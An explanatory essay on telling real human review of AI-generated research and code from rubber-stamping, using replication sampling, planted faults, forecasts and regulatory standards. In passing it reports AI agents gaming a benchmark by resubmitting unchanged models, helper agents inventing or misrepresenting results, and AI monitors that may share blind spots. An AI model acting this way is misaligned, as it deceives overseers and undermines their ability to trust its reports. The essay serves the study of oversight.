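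Somebody has to read the proofs for the other 58%, or about 216 main results if each family has one. An expert who spent a week on each would need more than four years, and no single expert knows all the fields involved. In August, OpenAI had published a smaller set of results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof of every argument.

Some of the October manuscripts may be impossible to review properly in their present form. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". If a reviewer approved such a proof, the review would be nominal, however long it had taken.

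A good first impression doesn't establish that a solution is correct. In February, OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that several AI solutions to these problems looked credible at first, but experts soon questioned them.

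On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Lean would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign, so the faulty argument had presumably not been checked in Lean. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but they include only the errors OpenAI's own audit found within a day, and more may surface. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI has promised to keep earlier versions public, so outsiders will be able to count any further errors.

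Fakti also reports that a company representative said about half of the results were released without full verification. A journal that accepted such work because of OpenAI's reputation would be rubber-stamping it, though openly publishing unverified work is not rubber-stamping.

Readers can also judge a checked proof, unlike an experimental result, without knowing how many other attempts failed. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. This selection doesn't make a checked proof any less valid. But a reviewer of an experiment needs to know how many attempts came before the one in the paper, because the best of many noisy results usually looks better than it really is.

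### Two panels for the same paper

When no checker exists, a conference can still measure how much a verdict depends on who reviews the paper. NeurIPS has done this twice. In 2014 the organisers sent 170 of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). They divided the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had the necessary expertise. To be fair to authors, they accepted a paper if either committee wanted to accept it.

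The organisers of the 2021 conference ran a similar experiment on 10% of submissions. The reviewers didn't know a second copy of the paper existed, according to the email to authors reproduced in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), so they couldn't defer to the other committee.

As Kirgis and colleagues summarise the results, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The two figures are consistent if each committee accepted about 25% of papers. Out of 100 papers, both committees would accept 12 or 13, and each would accept another 12 or 13 that the other rejected, for about 25 disagreements. Two committees that each picked 25 papers at random would disagree on 37 or 38, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

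This kind of disagreement shows that the verdicts are noisy, but not that anyone skipped the reading, since two careful reviewers can differ over whether a correct result is important.

Higher agreement between review panels can be a sign of worse review. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are wrong, and two panels examine all of them independently. Each panel rejects 60% of the wrong claims and 10% of the sound ones. On average, they will agree on 76 of the 100 claims. Two panels that approve everything unread will agree on all 100. Panels that start from the same persuasive AI summary are likely to agree on more than 76 but fewer than 100, and some of their agreement will come from deferring to the summary.

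A lab can test whether reviewers agree because they read the same AI write-up by giving some panels the full write-up and others only the question, methods and results. If panels with the write-up agree on 95% of claims and panels without it agree on 75%, the write-up is increasing agreement. It may do this by helping reviewers understand the work, or reviewers may simply be deferring to it. The lab can check for deference by changing what the write-up contains.

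### Changing the evidence

In an alteration test, the team gives different reviewers different versions of the same work and compares their verdicts. Unlike a planted-error test, it checks whether the verdict depends on the evidence at all, so it can work even when experts would disagree about what to call the fault.

The agent that studied personality had to drop its main claim after it gave a rival method the same training budget. A team could test reviewers with two versions of the paper that both make the original claim. One would include invented results in which the agent's favoured method also wins with equal training budgets, and the other would leave that comparison out. If reviewers approve both versions equally often, the comparison made no difference to their decision.

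The team can replace the results with ones that show no effect and keep the conclusion, or reverse the conclusion and keep the results. Reviewers who still approve are probably relying on the prose or the author's reputation.

Some alterations to a paper should leave the reviewer's verdict unchanged. For example, if the team reverses both the results and the conclusion, the evidence supports the opposite finding equally well. A reviewer who approves only one version may be approving whatever they expected to be true. Sometimes that is reasonable, because a surprising claim needs stronger evidence, so this version of the test works best on questions where nobody has a strong prior opinion.

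A few reviewers are enough only if altering the evidence greatly lowers the approval rate. Suppose reviewers approve 80% of papers with sound evidence and 40% of those with altered evidence. By the formula for comparing two rates, the team needs about 23 reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could get these from 23 papers by assigning one reviewer to each version of each paper. If altered evidence lowers approval only from 80% to 70%, the team needs nearly 300 reviews of each version.

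The team also learns nothing from the test if reviewers reject both versions for some other reason. Nguyen and Africa had so many objections to the agents' papers that removing one more control would hardly have changed their scores. The best material for the test is therefore work that would deserve approval unaltered. As with planted errors, somebody has to make sure the invented results never leave the test.

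### Replicating a sample of approved claims

A lab can check its approvals more directly by replicating a random sample of the approved work. The sample has to be random because people otherwise tend to choose claims that already look doubtful. The table gives the number of replications needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate among all approved claims is below 10% or below 5%.

| Failed replications | Replications needed to show a rate below 10% | Replications needed to show a rate below 5% |
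|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

The first row follows from the same reasoning as a perfect score on planted errors. If 10% of approved claims were wrong, 29 random ones would all replicate only 4.7% of the time. The lab has to fix the number of replications in advance, because adding more until the total looks good would make the result meaningless. A lab with few claims needs slightly fewer replications. For a lab that has approved only 100, 25 replications without a failure are enough to rule out 10 or more wrong claims.

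Suppose a lab approves 400 claims a year and wants to show that fewer than 5% are wrong. It has to replicate at least 59 of them, or about 15%. If each experiment takes half an hour on one processor, the whole sample needs about 30 hours. If each project takes six days, as the agents' projects did in Kirgis and colleagues' study, the sample needs nearly a year of running time, though the lab could run many of the projects at once.

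These numbers assume that claims fail independently. OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts failed together because they shared a faulty argument. If many of a lab's claims rest on the same dataset or piece of code, the lab should treat those claims as one item when it draws the sample.

Replications can also fail by chance. If each one has an 80% chance of confirming a true effect, about 12 of 59 true claims will seem to fail. The lab would then conclude that its reviewers were careless when they had made no mistakes. The lab can reduce this risk by making the replications larger than the original experiments, which raises the cost again.

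Repeating an analysis exactly won't expose a faulty framing. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers. Running it would presumably give the same numbers, but the objections from Nguyen and Africa would still stand. For part of the sample, the lab should therefore ask a second team to answer the original question with its own design before seeing the first answer.

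Replications take time, but on the day reviewers approve a claim, each can record the probability that it will replicate. The lab later compares these forecasts with the results. A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average of (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 for a successful replication and 0 for a failure.

Suppose the lab replicates 30 claims that reviewers A and B both approved, and 24 hold up. B had given every claim an 80% chance, which matches the overall replication rate. A had given 20 claims a 95% chance, of which 19 replicated, and the other 10 a 50% chance, of which 5 replicated. A's Brier score is 0.115 and B's is 0.16, where lower is better, because A could tell which claims were shaky. B could have made the same forecasts without reading the papers, by using the lab's usual success rate for every claim.

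A's forecasts are useful even before the results arrive, because colleagues can see which claims A approved with serious doubts. Identical forecasts from B are only a reason to ask questions, because the claims may have been equally strong, and some careful people dislike putting precise numbers on their doubts.

Kirgis and colleagues also used forecasts, but to predict how the agents would perform. Before the experiments, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance from the original authors. The median was 30%, but one person said 95%. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about failures expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve, but that didn't happen. Without a written record, some of them might later have misremembered their forecasts as correct.

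### Tracing what reviewers opened

A lab can log who opened the data and code behind a claim. A reviewer who approved the claim without opening either had to take the results on trust, much as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod hazard reports. But this is a fault only if the reviewer was supposed to check the results. NeurIPS, for example, tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments and doesn't expect them to verify every line.

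Opening a file is also weak evidence of reading it. Kirgis and colleagues describe one agent's code as a sprawling set of folders, so a reviewer could click through it for ten minutes and learn very little. A stronger test is to change one data file so that it no longer produces the numbers in the paper. A reviewer who reruns the analysis, rather than only downloading the files, will notice.

The review can contain evidence of careful reading. Nguyen pointed out that the main text of the agent's paper and its appendix gave different rules for triggering the alarm. He also asked why the agent had rewritten a published method whose code was freely available. A reviewer who had read only the abstract could hardly have come up with these points, but could have copied them from a chatbot.

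Reviewers also need to check AI agents' work against the full record of what the agents did. Kirgis and colleagues examined the agents' calls to the language model, with some help from AI, and found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers and caught all five, so none reached the final papers.

### What people checked in two AI-run projects

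In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the original authors gave the agents' papers substantive reviews. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8, and completed the engineering with almost no human help. The authors still rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6. They could explain why in detail because they had spent months on the same questions.

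However, the authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They also had no good paper to grade alongside the bad ones, so their scores alone can't show that they would have approved sound work. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about the AI reviewer that the agents consulted, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision but might have rejected any paper.

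That AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents mentioned this in their final reports. A manager who read only those reports would have seen a favourable review and might well have approved the work.

This kind of checking is too slow for large volumes. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because, they say, grading in such depth takes experts days. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers 1,601 methods for training small language models out of ten faults, such as deception and flattery. Agents also based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised the methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there were far more than a person could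 inspect by rerunning each one.

People did most of their checking before the agents started. For each candidate benchmark (a standard test of one of the faults), they inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses, and confirmed that the answer key was right and that the test provoked the behaviour it was meant to. A random sample of 25 examples would include at least one wrong answer 93% of the time if 10% of the key were wrong, but only 40% of the time if 2% were wrong. This inspection could catch a badly broken benchmark, but not a mistake in a method that an agent devised later.

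Claude models did the routine approvals. One checked each method's code against the rules, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. A third scanned the agents' logs afterwards for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601, mostly by agents that had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

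Chen and colleagues don't present this monitoring as human review, so it isn't nominal review. But the agents and their monitors were all Claude models and may share blind spots. People could estimate how much cheating the monitors missed by reading a random sample of the other 1,562 logs. If they read 59 and found none, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%, or at most 78 missed cases.

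The main safeguard was a benchmark for each fault that was hidden from the agents. A separate experiment shows why this was needed. When agents could improve their score on only one benchmark, the best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on it. On two related benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other. Someone who approved the method based on its first score would have missed how poorly it worked on other tests. In the main experiment, the top method for each of the ten faults did beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

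A hidden benchmark can't settle how to interpret the results. Chen and colleagues report that the agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat it as a direct comparison. A reviewer who read only the abstract wouldn't learn about the 150 attempts.

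They also report that the methods largely preserved the models' general abilities. Their automatic check rejected a method only if a score fell by more than the margin of error, roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the methods did no harm, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The ten cases involved only five models, so they aren't fully independent, but even five drops out of five would happen only once in 32 times.

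The automatic check couldn't detect this pattern because it judged each method separately. Chen and colleagues disclose the drops in an appendix, and a person who compared the ten results could see that they all changed in the same direction.

Their project would also be a good place to try forecasting. Each agent had to write a short paper about its method before training began and couldn't change it after seeing the result. Reviewers could read a random sample of these papers, predict whether each method would work on the hidden benchmark, and learn the result in about an hour.

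## Telling rubber-stamping from sensible delegation

People individually inspected few of the methods in Chen and colleagues' project, but they had checked the benchmarks in advance and hidden some of them from the agents. A lab where everyone had stopped reviewing the work could leave just as little evidence that anyone had read it.

When reviewers approve nearly everything quickly and without comment, there are three possible explanations. The work may have improved enough that careful reviewers find little to reject. Checking may have moved to plans, tests or machine review, making the final approval a formality. Or people may have stopped checking. The table shows what each explanation predicts if nothing else changes.

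| Indicator | The work improved | Checking moved | Checking stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Silent approvals | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Time per change | Still depends on length | Short at any length | Short at any length |
| Refusals late in a shift | Same as early | Same as early | Few all day, or fewer late |
| Overrides at final approval | Mostly of wrong outputs | Rare, unrelated to errors | Rare, unrelated to errors |
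| Planted faults caught by the approver | Most | Few | Few |
| Planted faults stopped by any check | Most | Most | Few |
| Questions about an approved change | Good answers on the code | Good answers on the plan or tests only | Poor answers |
| Faults found by a blind second review | Fewer than before | About as many as before | More than before |
| Escape rate, counting every check | Flat | Flat | Rises, after a delay |
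| Defects reaching users, per change | Fall | About the same | Rise, after a delay |

Approval rates and silence can't distinguish between the explanations. Fast approval is some evidence that improvement isn't the only cause, because sound code still takes time to read. Two tests with planted faults can distinguish all three. If the approver catches most of the faults, people are still checking. If the approver misses them but another check stops them, the checking has moved to another stage. For the second test, the team has to insert the faults before the first check runs and include kinds that a machine might catch.

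The explanations can also be true together, since reviewers tend to relax as agents improve. Suppose agents used to put 100 faults into a batch of changes and reviewers caught half. If agents now put only 50 into a batch of the same size and reviewers catch none, the number of defects per change that reach users stays the same.

Existing records show some signs of deliberate delegation. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects skipped review far more often for agents' tests than for agents' bug fixes, whereas the unreviewed share of human-written changes varied only between 8% and 14% by type. Reviewers who had given up on checking agents' work would probably skip every type equally often. But machine review doesn't account for most of the missing human review on GitHub. Duma and colleagues found that agents were the only reviewers of 22.6% of agent-written pull requests, while a far larger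 share had no recorded review at all.

### Approving each action or being ready to stop it

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Approving each step becomes impractical as tasks get longer. Anthropic estimated that, for agents customers had built on its models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. It judged only 0.8% of all actions irreversible, so someone who notices a mistake late can often still undo it. Experienced users approve less but interrupt more often, which suggests that some of them are watching. Anthropic therefore advised governments not to require approval of every action, which it thought would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

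The testers' approval of 86% of dangerous commands supports that advice. But at Anthropic's average rate, about eight of every 1,000 actions an agent takes would be irreversible, and a person has to be watching at the right moment to prevent them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) warns that agents act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can cascade. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the results before release. In other fields, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it.

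A company that relies on people being ready to intervene should test whether they are. It could stage a harmless simulation of an agent going wrong and time how long the person monitoring it takes to stop it. If a real agent would do damage within two minutes and people usually take ten to react, they cannot intervene in time, even if they often interrupt the agent for other reasons.

### Measuring how deeply people look

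He and his colleagues conclude that human attention and judgement become the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write. They recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer examine. A team that follows this advice can later show what it decided and why, unlike a team that drifted into approving everything.

Reviews can become shallower even when the share of work reviewed stays the same. In the open-source AI projects that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers, about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use had a human review in both early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 46% of their earlier level on those pull requests, and to 36% on AI-assisted ones.

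Regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code by then, and the comment rate was a little over a third of what it had been, which works out to roughly as many comments as before. These figures cover slightly different sets of pull requests, but they suggest that reviewers were spreading the same effort over more code rather than reducing it.

The paper cautions that people can lack understanding of the work while metrics hold steady, or still understand it when metrics change. It proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research at short notice, without letting them use AI to answer. A failed audit would pause any release that depends on the work. If nobody properly understands a quarter of a lab's projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If the share is 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the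 same chance. No lab has yet tried these audits, and the paper says its grading standards are immature.

Someone might fail such an audit and still be able to stop an agent in time. Whether failing matters depends on the fault. A person can see that an agent is deleting the wrong files without understanding its code, but only someone who understands an experiment is likely to notice that it measures the wrong thing.

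### Why nominal review can be worse than none

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents on algorithms such as those that advise judges on whether to release a defendant before trial. The policies let agencies use these algorithms as long as a person oversees the decisions, but Green found that most research suggests people can't do this reliably. Green calls this a regulatory loophole. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person is in charge on paper, and then blame that person when the algorithm is wrong.

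Expecting a later review can also make people less careful. Suppose authors and tests stop 60 of 100 faults, and a nominal reviewer catches 6 of the remaining 40, so 34 escape. If the authors knew that nobody would check after them, and they and the tests then stopped 70, only 30 would escape. In this example, nominal review does net harm if it makes authors miss more than six faults they would otherwise have stopped. Authors may not relax that much, but a council officer told the Grenfell inquiry that he had agreed to assess a product partly because he knew there would be a second check.

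Green would let governments keep human oversight, but an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using it. Similarly, a software company could test its reviewers with planted faults before relying on their approval. Green's evidence may understate how well people can review code, since a reviewer can run a program but a judge can't find out in advance what a defendant will do.

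Measuring review can also shift blame if managers punish whoever fails the test. To prevent this, the comprehension-audit proposal makes understanding a collective responsibility and bars the use of failed tests in performance reviews.

### What regulators treat as empty review

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the more detailed official account. British law restricts when a computer can make significant decisions about people, such as refusing a loan, without "meaningful human involvement". The ICO has long held that such rules still apply if a human has only "rubber-stamped" the decision.

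In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO says that for every decision, the reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limitations, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks have had no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the reviewer was involved, but sets no minimum review time or maximum approval rate.

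Under this approach, a company that delegates a decision to a machine must treat that decision as automated and provide the safeguards the law requires. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, and the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations were inconsistent in how they implemented meaningful human involvement.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must enable the people overseeing those systems to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Those people must also be able to override the output and stop the system. The article requires two people to confirm each result only for certain biometric identification systems, with exceptions.

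An overseer can be aware of automation bias without resisting it, and Article 14 gives no test for whether they have resisted it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also describe an uneven division of responsibility for the problem between the companies that provide these systems and those that use them. The rules aren't in force yet. They are due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

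Neither text was written for code review, but the ICO's criteria would be a sensible starting point for a team that wants to define it.

### One team's numbers

Suppose five reviewers review 1,000 AI-written changes in a quarter. They approve 96% and typically spend 40 seconds on a 60-line change. The team plants 20 faults, four per reviewer, all of a kind that its tests and AI reviewer miss. The human reviewers catch three. The escape rate, which treats a fault as caught if any check catches it, has stayed at 30% for a year.

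The 96% is compatible with all three explanations. But reviewing 60 lines in 40 seconds is a rate of 5,400 lines an hour, more than five times the speed at which, according to the Cisco article, reviewers are probably not looking at the code. Unless the reviewers read the code somewhere else, better work can't fully explain the 96%.

Catching three of 20 faults is a detection rate of 15%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 38%. Reviewers who caught half of such faults would catch three or fewer in only about one in 780 tests. The interval assumes that the 20 results are independent, which they may not be. If one reviewer caught all three, the other four caught none of their 16, and the team's average isn't close to any individual reviewer's rate.

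Two mistakes in the test could still make careful reviewers look careless. The faults may have been too obscure, which the team can check by seeing whether engineers with plenty of time can find them. Or the reviewers may have read each change in an editor before the team inserted the fault.

The flat escape rate is harder to interpret. Suppose that a year ago the tests caught 25 of every 100 faults and reviewers caught 45 of the other 75, so 30 escaped. If the tests now catch 65 and reviewers catch 5 of the other 35, 30 still escape, although the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 60% to about 15%. The escape rate would also be flat if the tests had caught 65 and the reviewers 5 all along. But if the reviewers' catch rate had fallen that far while the tests still caught only 25, about 64 faults would now escape. So if the team has waited long enough for defects to surface, a flat escape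 rate is evidence against a recent collapse in review that nothing else has made up for.

If the test was fair, the team can be very confident that its approvals are a formality for faults that the automated checks miss. It can't call this sensible delegation, because no other check catches those faults either. It can be much less sure that users are worse off than a year ago, and they may not be, since the escape rate has stayed flat.

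The team also needs to know what share of ordinary bugs the tests and AI review catch. It could insert 20 typical past bugs before those checks run, without excluding any that a machine might catch. If the checks caught 18, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from 68% to 99%. That would support letting low-risk changes through without human review, openly labelled as machine-approved.

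The 1,000 decisions now take the reviewers about 11 hours. In the same time, they could read the 74 riskiest changes at nine minutes each.
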